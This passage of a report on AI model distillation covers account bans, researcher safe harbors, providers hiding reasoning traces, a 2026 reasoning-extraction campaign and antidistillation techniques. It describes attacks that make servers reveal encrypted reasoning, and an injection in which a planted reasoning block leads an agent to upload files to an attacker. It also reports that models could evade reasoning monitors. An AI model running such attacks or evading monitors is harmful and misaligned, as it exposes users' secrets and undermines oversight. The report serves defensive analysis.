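Rate limits on single accounts do little against an operation of this size. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer might reach legitimately. A limit on all users' combined queries would be harder to evade. But Carlini and colleagues, who considered such a limit as a defense against their own attack, warn that the provider would have to keep a record of all users' queries, which would create significant privacy risks.

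Detection works better because it looks for accounts that behave alike. A single request for a careful data analysis is unremarkable, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of one arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It also found accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and traced some of them to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the people trying to copy it bought access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers.

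Providers have stepped up enforcement during 2026. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes its use of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI closes thousands of coordinated accounts a week, and in some weeks tens of thousands, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese press report on the announcement. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) cites people familiar with Google DeepMind's internal discussions, who say it is also banning suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that its new methods have cut the data copyists collect by around 90 to 99%.

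This large reduction suggests that query-level defences can work even though a banned copyist can open new accounts. It doesn't show how many honest users the same methods catch. If a company closed 20,000 accounts in a week and was right about 99.5% of them, it would still have shut out 100 people who had done nothing wrong.

In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend that American AI companies go beyond bans and subtly alter their models' responses to suspected copyists, so that the copied models perform worse. The agencies also recommend that AI companies, cloud providers and resellers share what they know about suspects.

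Altered answers are a worse problem for a researcher than a ban. A banned researcher knows they have lost access, but one whom a detector has wrongly flagged might go on testing for weeks and publish findings about answers that no ordinary customer would get. A company that logged which answers it had altered would know this, but it couldn't warn the researcher without also showing copyists how to tell when they had been caught. Simple noise may also do little to prevent copying. In one of the studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, disturbing the explanations changed the accuracy of the stolen model by at most 0.65 percentage points.

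### Researchers who look like attackers

A large safety test can look like an adversary's queries. The NSA, CISA and FBI tell companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage. Anthropic looks for high volume in a few areas, repetitive prompts and attempts to draw out reasoning. A safety researcher can match every one of these signs by opening a new account, sending thousands of versions of one prompt and asking the model to lay out its reasoning.

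A ban also hurts a researcher more than a reseller. A reseller with 20,000 accounts can replace one within the day, while a researcher probably has only one, perhaps in their own name and with other projects depending on it. In the terms of Park and Park's proof about open and closed systems, bans raise the cost of examining a model most for honest people.

Researchers had complained about account suspensions before the recent crackdown. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. After one artist showed that its model reproduced copyrighted images, the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, and it also blocked credit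 cards and email addresses, so he couldn't easily open new accounts. His costs soon reached hundreds of dollars.

Fear of a ban limits research even where companies seldom enforce their rules. In informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues, along with other researchers, described choosing milder tests than they thought the risks called for and sharing findings only with close contacts. Many waited to see what happened to whoever went first. These researchers aren't a representative sample, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. The sample leaves out people the rules deterred entirely, so it may understate the problem.

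Query-level defences can weaken the owner's oversight if they scare away outside researchers. The owner still sees everything inside its model, but it doesn't think of every test, and without outside help it may not know where to look. Outside researchers working on released models found that some safeguards failed when people wrote in less widely spoken languages, and that customers could use the companies' own fine-tuning services to remove safeguards undetected.

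### The safe-harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two voluntary commitments. One, a legal safe harbor, was a promise not to sue anyone who did research in good faith and followed the company's disclosure policy. In the United States, this would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law, and under the part of copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks. The researcher would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and leave other people's data alone. The company could not be the only judge of good faith, as Anthropic and Meta then were under their own policies.

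A company that promises not to sue can still suspend accounts, so they also proposed a technical safe harbor, which could work in either of two ways. Universities or non-profit bodies could approve researchers in advance and give them access through traceable keys, with each institution answerable for misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan already played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a company could suspend accounts as before but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers, and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended.

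The main difficulty for providers, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, is telling researchers from attackers without spending a lot. Companies already had a backlog of applications to their research programmes and few people to process them. Some might not want to let anyone else decide who gets access. Longpre and colleagues considered the problem solvable, and argued that their scheme wouldn't help malicious users because it would protect only people who could later show they had followed the rules.

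Events since then have strengthened the providers' case, because copyists have been posing as the people a safe harbor would protect. Anthropic says that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited the routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and it has tightened its checks on all three.

Judging conduct afterwards also suits some research better than others. When someone finds a way around a model's safeguards and reports it, the company can repair the flaw, so reviewing their conduct a month later does no harm. But a later review can't stop someone who has already collected a million answers to train a rival model. Approval in advance fits that risk better, because the company can set a limit on each institution's keys and see at once who has exceeded it. However, companies might approve only a few favoured partners, leaving researchers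 without the right connections no better off.

### Research programmes in 2026

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft in 2024, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though it remained unclear what that covered. OpenAI still invites good-faith security research and pays for reports of flaws through a bug bounty. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) pointed out that the US Congress had encouraged bounties and legal protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research. Security research includes trying to break into an account, while safety research includes trying to get a model to explain how to make a weapon.

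In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, announced a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research. An organisation that adopts it authorises the testing and gives researchers legal protection. According to CyberScoop, the framework covers AI safety and other unintended behaviour and builds on the Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research.

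This resembles the legal half of Longpre and colleagues' proposal. The technical half matters more now that companies close thousands of accounts. If a detector mistakes a researcher for someone trying to copy the model, the researcher needs someone at the company to review the case and reopen the account. When Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies in 2024, they found evidence of an appeals process at only three.

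## Hiding a model's reasoning from customers: OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from customers since September 2024, when it released o1, its first model to write a long chain of thought before answering. Customers got a model-written summary instead. The reasons in OpenAI's announcement included user experience, competitive advantage and safety. OpenAI wanted to read the chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user, and it argued that this would work only if the model could write down its thoughts unaltered. It therefore would not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users, and it didn't want users to see text that lacked this training.

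### How hiding the trace could help the owner

On this argument, hiding the trace from customers makes it more useful to OpenAI. If customers could read o1's trace, OpenAI would have to answer for its contents and would come under pressure to remove insults, dangerous instructions and half-formed plans to mislead the user. The easiest way is to reward the model for not writing them. But the model might learn only to leave them out while behaving as before, and OpenAI's monitor would then miss the behavior it is meant to catch.

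Untrained traces contain things a company wouldn't want to publish. For *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 what car makers should do to make cars harder to steal. The answer was harmless, but the hidden reasoning went through the weaknesses thieves exploit. Developers train models to keep such material out of their answers, but hesitate to train the reasoning the same way because that could make it harder to monitor.

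This is a good argument against training on the trace, and a fairly good one against showing the raw text to strangers. It is a much weaker argument for withholding the text from an auditor or a vetted customer, who would put little pressure on OpenAI to clean it up. The commercial reason applies even to traces that are suitable for publication, because a rival could still learn from them. A company can also publish raw traces and accept the embarrassment, as DeepSeek does with its R1 model.

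A company that hides a model's reasoning from customers may still be unable to rely on that reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes keeping reasoning monitorable as a core goal of the company's research programme. It also reports that models of this class could evade the company's reasoning monitors, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which the models were told to try.

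### Sending customers text they can't read

A conversation with an agent may take hundreds of requests, and the model needs its earlier reasoning to carry on where it stopped. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose to send that reasoning to the customer as encrypted text rather than store it on their own servers. The customer's software returns the text with the next request, and the company's servers decrypt it for the model.

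The encryption stops customers from reading the reasoning, and a built-in check reveals whether anyone has altered it. The arrangement also saves the company the cost of storing the reasoning. Because the company holds the key, its safety team can in principle read everything. But if the company keeps no copy, it can read the reasoning only while handling a request. It could not investigate a month later why an agent had misbehaved unless the customer still had the encrypted block.

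None of the companies had published a detailed description of its encryption by July 2026. From the outside, each seemed to use a single key for all its blocks. Nothing tied a block to the customer or conversation it came from, and often nothing tied it to a particular model. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in May that customers could move blocks between conversations, and said the providers did not acknowledge that this had any security implications.

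### What researchers recovered

In early July, Panfilov and colleagues got weaker models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reveal reasoning that other models from the same company had written. They didn't need the key, because the companies' servers decrypted the encrypted reasoning for them. Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key, but here the enemy could get the servers to use the key on request, which is nearly as good as having it.

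The researchers could not easily prove that the recovered text was the original reasoning, since they had nothing to compare it with. They instead checked its length on 120 programming problems, and it usually had about as many tokens as the provider had billed for reasoning. A model could in theory have invented text of the right length, but it would be odd for it to do so repeatedly, and the recovered text also contained real secrets.

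Many of those secrets came from other people's conversations. Developers often publish logs of their agents' work, and they had left in the encrypted blocks without knowing what they contained. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from public sites and decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning. They recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to online services. Of these, 62 service keys and 33 passwords came from sessions with real users rather than benchmarks.

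Much of the personal data belonged to people invented for benchmarks, and a language model did the labelling, so the totals are approximate. Leaks appeared in only 0.3% of blocks, but a session contains many blocks, and 4.9% of sessions had at least one leak.

Asking an agent to remove the secrets from a project before publishing it could make the problem worse, because the agent sometimes listed them in its hidden reasoning to keep track of what to remove. The user could then check the visible text, find no secrets, and unknowingly publish them. In a broader count of sensitive items, 64 of the 704 from real users' sessions did not appear anywhere in the visible conversation.

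An attacker could also insert text into the hidden reasoning. In one test, Panfilov and colleagues planted an instruction in an encrypted block and added the block to a long session of AI research. When an agent resumed the session, it treated the instruction as its own earlier reasoning and repeatedly uploaded a file about its work to the attacker's server. A customer monitoring the visible conversation would have seen the uploads but not the instruction that caused them.

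All the companies acknowledged the report, and the same attacks then stopped working. Panfilov and colleagues had suggested tying each block to the customer and conversation that produced it, or keeping the reasoning on the company's servers and sending customers only a reference number. Server storage costs more, but customers would have no reasoning to leak, and the owner's safety team would have a complete record. A company could also delete the reasoning after every turn, as some already allow, which would prevent theft from old logs but also destroy the owner's evidence.

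None of these repairs makes the text completely secret. A model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it, so someone may always find a way to make the model repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore describe encrypted reasoning as at best "semi-hidden" and advise customers not to trust it with confidential data.

### The campaign of July 2026

Other people were already exploiting the weakness. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation to extract reasoning from the company's models. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got a model to reproduce it in another, without breaking the encryption or getting into stored conversations.

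Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw the first activity on 1 July. That was about a month after Green's public warning, though there is no evidence that the operators had read it. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users, an average of four each, which is too few to trigger a rate limit. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The requests were attempts, so the figures don't measure how much reasoning the operators obtained.

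OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. It wasn't sure that the rest was connected. As Johnson points out, OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution, and it told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. This may be prudent, since publishing evidence often shows culprits how they were caught, but it means outsiders can't check the attribution.

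Moonshot had faced a similar accusation in February, when Anthropic said that the company had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also said that information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, which is more specific than anything OpenAI offered. When Panfilov and colleagues started Kimi K3's reasoning with a few words of Claude's, Kimi's style became more like Claude's, and some of its answers were almost the same. This analysis, which they treat as exploratory, is consistent with Moonshot having trained on Claude's text. It can't show where Moonshot got the text, and it isn't evidence about who attacked OpenAI.

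The American government takes the companies' side. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI names Moonshot and five other Chinese companies, and lists extracting reasoning among their more advanced tactics. China's commerce ministry said on 9 September that the allegations had no factual or legal basis, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

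### From 54% to 0.2%

OpenAI said in September that it had fixed the bug that let reasoning move between conversations. On 20 November it published a fuller account of its defences. According to a Japanese press report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), the success rate of attacks that extract reasoning fell from 54% to 0.2% in OpenAI's internal tests.

OpenAI now uses attacks that worked in the past to train the model itself to recognise and refuse requests for its reasoning, while still giving ordinary explanations. Whether this training also makes the reasoning less candid is a separate question. One classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, screens for suspicious requests, and another checks what the model sends back. The second also checks tool calls, the instructions a model sends to other programs, because reasoning could leak there even if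 the answer contained none.

OpenAI has also tied each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If anyone changes an earlier message, the system discards all the reasoning that came after it. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read reasoning from newer ones.

To test these defences, OpenAI had six AI models attack its own models. The attackers could adapt as they went but had only the information available to an outside customer. Attempts to extract reasoning about an earlier question succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with the defences it had at its release in September, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

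If each of the 16,000 requests at the July peak had been an attack of this kind, the copyists would have got 8,640 traces at a 54% success rate and 32 at 0.2%. The real numbers would be less tidy, but the difference is large. GPT-6 Astra came out more than a month after OpenAI had stopped the July campaign, and OpenAI's own attackers could still get its earlier reasoning 54% of the time.

The comparison changes both the model and the defences, so it can't separate their effects. An average over six attackers may also hide one that did much better than the others, and human attackers will look for methods that none of the six tried. 新智元 reports that OpenAI turns each successful attack it catches into a test for later versions. This should stop old methods from working again, but it can't do much about new ones.

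The protection also causes some problems for legitimate developers. They commonly shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary or trimming the results of tool calls. With the new models, either change deletes the later reasoning, so the model has to work things out again. This takes more time and money, and the answer may be worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without editing its existing content, or to shorten it with the company's own compaction tool, which preserves the reasoning.

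Compaction also gives OpenAI more to secure, because it lets customers carry hidden text around. In October, the security firm Xint said that a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process had let researchers move reasoning between models (Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

### Can copyists do without the traces?

This effort makes sense only if the raw reasoning would help a copyist much more than what customers already see. OpenAI tested this by training two copies of the same model on an Astra-class model's work on programming and defensive security tasks. One copy learned from the full reasoning and the other from the summaries. OpenAI then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The table gives their scores on two cybersecurity tests. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit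 known weaknesses in software such as web browsers.

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The full reasoning helped in every case. OpenAI also concludes that even records of permitted, defensive work can teach skills that carry over to attacks. If so, checking that a customer's task is harmless isn't enough to make the raw text safe to hand out.

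These scores come from the setting with the highest reasoning limit, about 520,000 tokens. With a limit of only about 16,000, the model trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.6% for the model trained on full traces. Perhaps the second model had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Someone who wanted a cheap, fast copy might therefore gain little from the full traces.

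Two papers by outside researchers are less favourable to hiding reasoning. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) generated imitation reasoning using only the answers and summaries that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini gives customers, then trained small models on it. A version of Meta's Llama trained this way scored 52.4% on the MATH500 set of competition problems, compared with 16.4% when trained on the answers and summaries themselves. A version of the Chinese model Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench, a test of physics, chemistry and mathematics, compared with 19.7% when trained on a weaker model's reasoning traces.

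Some of these gains look larger than they are, because training on answers alone can make a model worse. Qwen scored 71.2% on MATH500 before any extra training and 61.0% after training on another model's answers. Panfilov and colleagues cite a score of 76.0% for Qwen after it trained on the imitation reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini. That would be about five points above its original score, which is useful to someone copying a model but a much smaller gain than Llama's.

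The models in this work were also small, so the results don't establish that a rival could rebuild a frontier model from summaries. They do show that the hidden text isn't essential for training. In some cases models learned better from the imitation reasoning than from the real reasoning, probably because real reasoning contains dead ends.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers test these defences too early. Most tests measure the copy right after it has trained on the stolen data, but a real copyist would go on to use reinforcement learning. In their experiments, after reinforcement learning, data that is easy to get from current services improved reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did. They conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough for someone to reconstruct the reasoning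 approximately.

OpenAI's results seem to contradict this, since its full-trace model stayed ahead after reinforcement learning. Its lead grew from 6.4 points to 9.8 on ExploitBench and shrank from 11.8 to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro. But OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, and it trained the summary-only model without first turning the summaries into imitation reasoning. A determined copyist would do that and use more reinforcement learning. Even in OpenAI's tests, the summary-only model scored higher on both benchmarks after reinforcement learning than the full-trace model had before it.

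Hiding the reasoning traces probably makes copying slower and more expensive without preventing it. That can still help a lot in a race where a few months matter. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, notes that a copy's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copyist can get and how much computing power they have for training. Hiding the traces makes each output less useful, so the copyist needs more of both.

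Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that withdrawing the summaries as well would do little to hinder copying. They tested their method on R1, whose real reasoning is public, and scored the overlap between the imitated reasoning and the original on a scale of 0 to 100. The score was 53 with summaries and 49 without. They think this measure understates how much summaries help. Withdrawing the summaries would make the imitations somewhat worse, but it would also remove customers' only view of the reasoning.

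### Customers who answer for their agents

A company that gives an agent access to its files is responsible for what the agent does. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, complains that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what went wrong. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and without it a customer may find out only after the agent has deleted something.

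OpenAI's own practice supports this complaint, because the company monitors its coding agents' reasoning as well as their actions. A customer running a similar agent can see only its actions, its answers and a summary of its reasoning.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that hiding the trace had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it said it would teach o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in its answer, and it offered the summary. This is a reasonable substitute for a customer who wants to follow a piece of mathematics, but a poor one for a customer who suspects the agent of misbehaving, because the agent writes the answer and may leave out what the customer is looking for.

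The summary comes from a different model, but it can mislead too. Panfilov and colleagues found a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, though they give no overall rate. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 began its raw reasoning on a geometry problem from a well-known competition by recognising the problem and stating the correct answer. The summary described a derivation from the law of cosines and left out that Claude had recalled the answer. Such a summary could mislead a customer trying to work out whether an agent had checked something or only remembered it.

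Outsiders learned this from an attack that no longer works. Since 20 November, OpenAI's usage policy has also explicitly forbidden attempts to extract protected reasoning, even by people who don't train a model. Researchers would now need the company's permission to check the summaries against the originals. The ban protects OpenAI from people who would copy its work, but independent researchers can now do less to test the summaries, so customers have to trust them more.

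The best argument for hiding the raw reasoning is that providers can't show it to honest customers without also showing it to copyists, who open accounts in the same way. OpenAI's experiment suggests that a large collection of full traces would help spread offensive skills to models with fewer safeguards. That risk has to be weighed against customers' interest in debugging their agents, and for the newest models, hiding the reasoning is defensible.

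The case for hiding a model's reasoning gets weaker as the model ages. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that companies consider ending the encryption for models that are no longer at the frontier, so that many more people could watch how they reason. A rival would gain less from an old model's traces, and customers still using the model could again see some of its reasoning. They also ask providers to at least tell customers when personal data has entered the hidden reasoning. Such a warning would have helped the developers who published their own passwords, and it would give someone trying to copy the model almost nothing to train on.

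### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google hide their models' reasoning in much the same way as OpenAI. The companies differ mostly in how far their encrypted blocks could be moved before the summer of 2026 and in what each company has done since.

| Company | What customers get | Which other models could read a block in July 2026 | Changes since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary and an encrypted block | GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from earlier generations | Blocks tied to their conversation; older models shut out; new classifiers |
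| Anthropic | An encrypted block, with a summary only on request for many models | Any Claude model tested, except that none could read Fable 5's blocks | New classifiers; some developers had to change their software |
| Google | An encrypted block, with the readable text hidden or heavily summarised | Any Gemini model tested | The researchers' attack stopped working |

The exception for Claude Fable 5 shows that Anthropic could already keep one model's reasoning away from the others. It presumably hadn't done so for its other models because the shared format lets a customer switch to a cheaper model halfway through a task and have the new model carry on from the old one's reasoning.

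Anthropic has been more open than OpenAI about how its defences affect honest customers. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic says its new classifiers mistakenly block under 0.1% of legitimate requests, while OpenAI's November account gave no such figure. At that rate, a company whose agents send 10,000 legitimate requests a week would have fewer than ten blocked. Anthropic also lists as a drawback that it charges for blocked requests.

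## Rewriting reasoning traces so that copies learn less

A summary leaves out much of a model's reasoning, but copyists can still learn from it. Since 2025, researchers have proposed another compromise, called antidistillation. The company shows customers a reasoning trace but chooses or edits the wording so that a model trained on it learns little. Ideally, honest customers can still follow the trace.

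Researchers call the original model the teacher and the copy the student. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) sets two aims for altering the teacher's output. A student trained on the altered text should do worse at a chosen task than one trained on the ordinary output, and the altered text should still be text the teacher could plausibly have written.

### Choosing words that teach badly

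A language model writes by repeatedly drawing a token at random according to its probabilities. Antidistillation sampling shifts those probabilities towards tokens that make bad training data. The owner doesn't know which model a copyist will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. Each possible next token gets a score:

score = log *p* / τ + λΔ

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for the token, and τ is the temperature, which sets how random the output is. Δ estimates how much worse the proxy would become at the chosen task if it trained on that token, and λ is the strength of the defence. The teacher draws each token with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. If two tokens are equally probable and λΔ is 0.7 higher for one of them, the teacher is about twice as likely to write that one.

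Training the proxy on every possible token to find Δ would take far too long, so Savani and colleagues keep two copies of the proxy and alter one slightly to make it worse at the task. A token scores higher if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the unaltered copy does, because a student that learns to predict such tokens becomes more like the worse copy.

They tested this using a version of the Chinese model Qwen with seven billion parameters (weights) as the teacher. At one setting, the teacher still got 70% of problems right, while a Llama student trained on its traces did worse than before training. Making the teacher's output more random had the same effect on the student only when the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

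Even so, 70% is poor for a teacher that can do much better. In *Answer-then-Edit*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran antidistillation sampling on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the same teacher's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.7%. Its mistakes roughly tripled, and few customers would pay for a model that much worse.

Two other methods build the defence through training. *DOGe* (2025) retrains the teacher's last layer so that its output differs from what proxy students would predict. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) leaves the teacher unchanged and trains a small add-on, CALA, that adjusts its token scores. CALA is much faster than antidistillation sampling. A batch of answers took 31.5 seconds with CALA, 89.2 seconds with antidistillation sampling and 25.8 seconds with no defence. CALA lowered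 the student's score only slightly more than antidistillation sampling did. With the teacher at about 79 to 80% on GSM8K, the student reached 47.7% under CALA and 50.8% under antidistillation sampling.

More importantly for overseers, Dao and colleagues found that antidistillation sampling sometimes left the teacher's final answer correct but turned its reasoning into meaningless tokens, broken fragments or passages in another language. They call this "anti-distillation hacking", and a test that checks only the teacher's answers would miss it. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average about 59% of a trace written this way had no meaningful content.

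Dao and colleagues also ran a blind check of the logic in 100 GSM8K traces. The reasoning was strictly valid in 36 of 50 traces written with CALA and 31 of 50 written with antidistillation sampling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The check included no ordinary traces, so it can't show how many of the faults came from the defences.

### Editing a finished trace

Li and colleagues rewrite the trace after the teacher model has solved the problem as usual. A small model reduces the trace to an outline of abstract steps, noting which steps depend on which. A program then merges some of the steps into larger blocks. The teacher model turns the outline back into prose, with instructions to leave out intermediate details, loosen the order and write in a dense, formal style. The original answer goes at the end, unchanged. The idea comes from research on teaching, which finds that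 students learn less from badly presented material.

The table compares this method with two that disturb generation. The student is a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen. MATH is a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects.

| Test | Model | Ordinary traces | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Answer-then-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Teacher | 90.7% | 71.7% | 91.8% | 90.7% |
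| GSM8K | Student | 74.2% | 38.9% | 72.8% | 11.2% |
| MATH | Teacher | 73.2% | 56.5% | 73.5% | 73.2% |
| MATH | Student | 44.3% | 24.6% | 41.0% | 12.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Teacher | 50.8% | 33.8% | 50.3% | 50.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Student | 31.3% | 20.6% | 28.1% | 12.0% |

DOGe barely reduced the student's performance. Answer-then-Edit reduced it most without lowering the teacher's accuracy, but roughly doubled the processing. Much of the effect came from omitting parts of the reasoning. On GSM8K, using only the outline, with its steps joined together, cut the student's score from 74.2% to 48.3%.

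A language model scored the rewritten traces at most 6.2% lower than the originals for how natural they sounded, compared with 27.2 to 46.8% lower for antidistillation sampling. But the judge scored coherence and style, so a trace could score well and still explain very little. A customer who wants to find the mistake in a calculation needs the intermediate steps that the rewriting leaves out.

Hartman and colleagues' method, TARS, deletes sentences instead of rewriting them. Earlier interpretability research found that a few sentences in a trace, called thought anchors, have an unusually strong influence on what follows. Many of them are plans or second thoughts, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". TARS finds them by measuring which sentences the model keeps attending to many steps later. It then deletes up to a set number of them, starting with expressions of uncertainty, then plans, then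 self-checks. It never deletes the problem statement or the final answer.

The tests used teachers with seven and twelve billion parameters and students with one to three billion. Students did worse as TARS deleted more sentences, and a comparison with random deletions indicated that the choice of sentences mattered. The teacher's accuracy stayed at 54.7% on MATH and 88.9% on GSM8K because TARS left its answers unchanged.

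However, the deletions also made the traces worse for customers. On MATH, a language model's rating of the traces fell from 4.62 to 4.34 after five sentences were deleted, and to 2.56 after thirty. On GSM8K, thirty deletions lowered the rating from 4.89 to 1.06, presumably because they leave little of a solution to a grade-school problem.

*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) also changes the trace without changing the teacher model. Hartman and colleagues describe its method as training a language model to remove the "self-talk". The method worked on student models of up to 32 billion parameters, far larger than those in the other tests.

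These comparisons depend heavily on how researchers set up the rival method. At the weakest setting Hartman and colleagues tried, antidistillation sampling cut the teacher's GSM8K score from 88.9% to 38.6%. When Dao and colleagues ran it on the same teacher, the teacher still scored 89.7%. Each group also found that its own method did better overall, so a test by researchers without a competing method would be useful.

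### What the owner can still read

If the company edits only the customer's copy and stores the original, its own safety team loses nothing.

A company that disturbs generation has no undisturbed original to store. Its log accurately records the tokens the model wrote, but the defence influenced which tokens those were. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so the disturbance can change how the reasoning develops.

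| Method | What it changes | The owner's record |
|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | The choice of each token | Disturbed |
| DOGe | The model's last layer | Disturbed |
| CALA | Token scores, through an add-on | Disturbed while the add-on is active |
| TARS | A finished trace, by deleting sentences | Intact if stored |
| Answer-then-Edit | A finished trace, by rewriting it | Intact if stored |
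| Information-preserving reformulation | A finished trace, by rewriting it | Intact if stored |

CALA has a strength setting, and at zero the teacher behaves exactly as it did without the defence. The owner could therefore set the strength to zero and ask the same question again. That might be enough for a mathematics problem, but if an agent has deleted a customer's files, investigators need the reasoning from the run in which it deleted them, and a new run may go differently.

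The main experiments by Savani, Hartman, Li, Dao and their colleagues didn't test whether the owner could still monitor the model. They measured the accuracy of teachers and students and the quality of the text, mostly on mathematics and exam questions, where there was no misbehaviour to catch. A simple test would be to give a monitor ordinary and disturbed traces from a model known to misbehave, and compare how often it detects the misbehaviour. A monitor would very likely do worse on a trace that is more than half nonsense, but a mild disturbance might do no harm. DOGe and CALA need a separate check because they involve training, which can make a model's reasoning less candid even when nobody intends it.

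### Students that go on learning

All these results come from students that had no reinforcement learning after training on the traces. Javaheri and colleagues added that step when they tested antidistillation sampling with a Qwen student of half a billion parameters. They used low, mild and high settings, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level.

After reinforcement learning, students trained on the low and mild versions did almost as well as one trained on clean traces. They also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the spoiled traces had still helped them. Only the high setting did lasting damage, but it also made the teacher too bad to be worth copying. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a company, because customers would move to a better model.

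They didn't test TARS or Answer-then-Edit in this way. Both remove information from the trace, which should make the original harder to reconstruct. But part of the student's collapse under Answer-then-Edit may come from learning to skip its working, and reinforcement learning might well correct that habit. Until someone runs the experiment, we can't infer much from a student score of 11.2% about how well a well-funded rival's final model would perform.

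A copyist may also be able to undo some of the damage by filtering the data. Dao and colleagues found that a simple filter raised the student's GSM8K score under CALA's strongest setting from 34.2% to 44.6%, but made little difference under the weakest.

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence applied to single answers can stop copying. A mathematician and someone copying the model may both ask for every step of a proof to learn how to do it, so leaving out steps hurts both. The researchers make an exception for narrow fields where the risk justifies the inconvenience. For example, Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering some cybersecurity questions, and reportedly foiled a rival that wanted to use its answers to improve a model's hacking skills.

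### What Anthropic does

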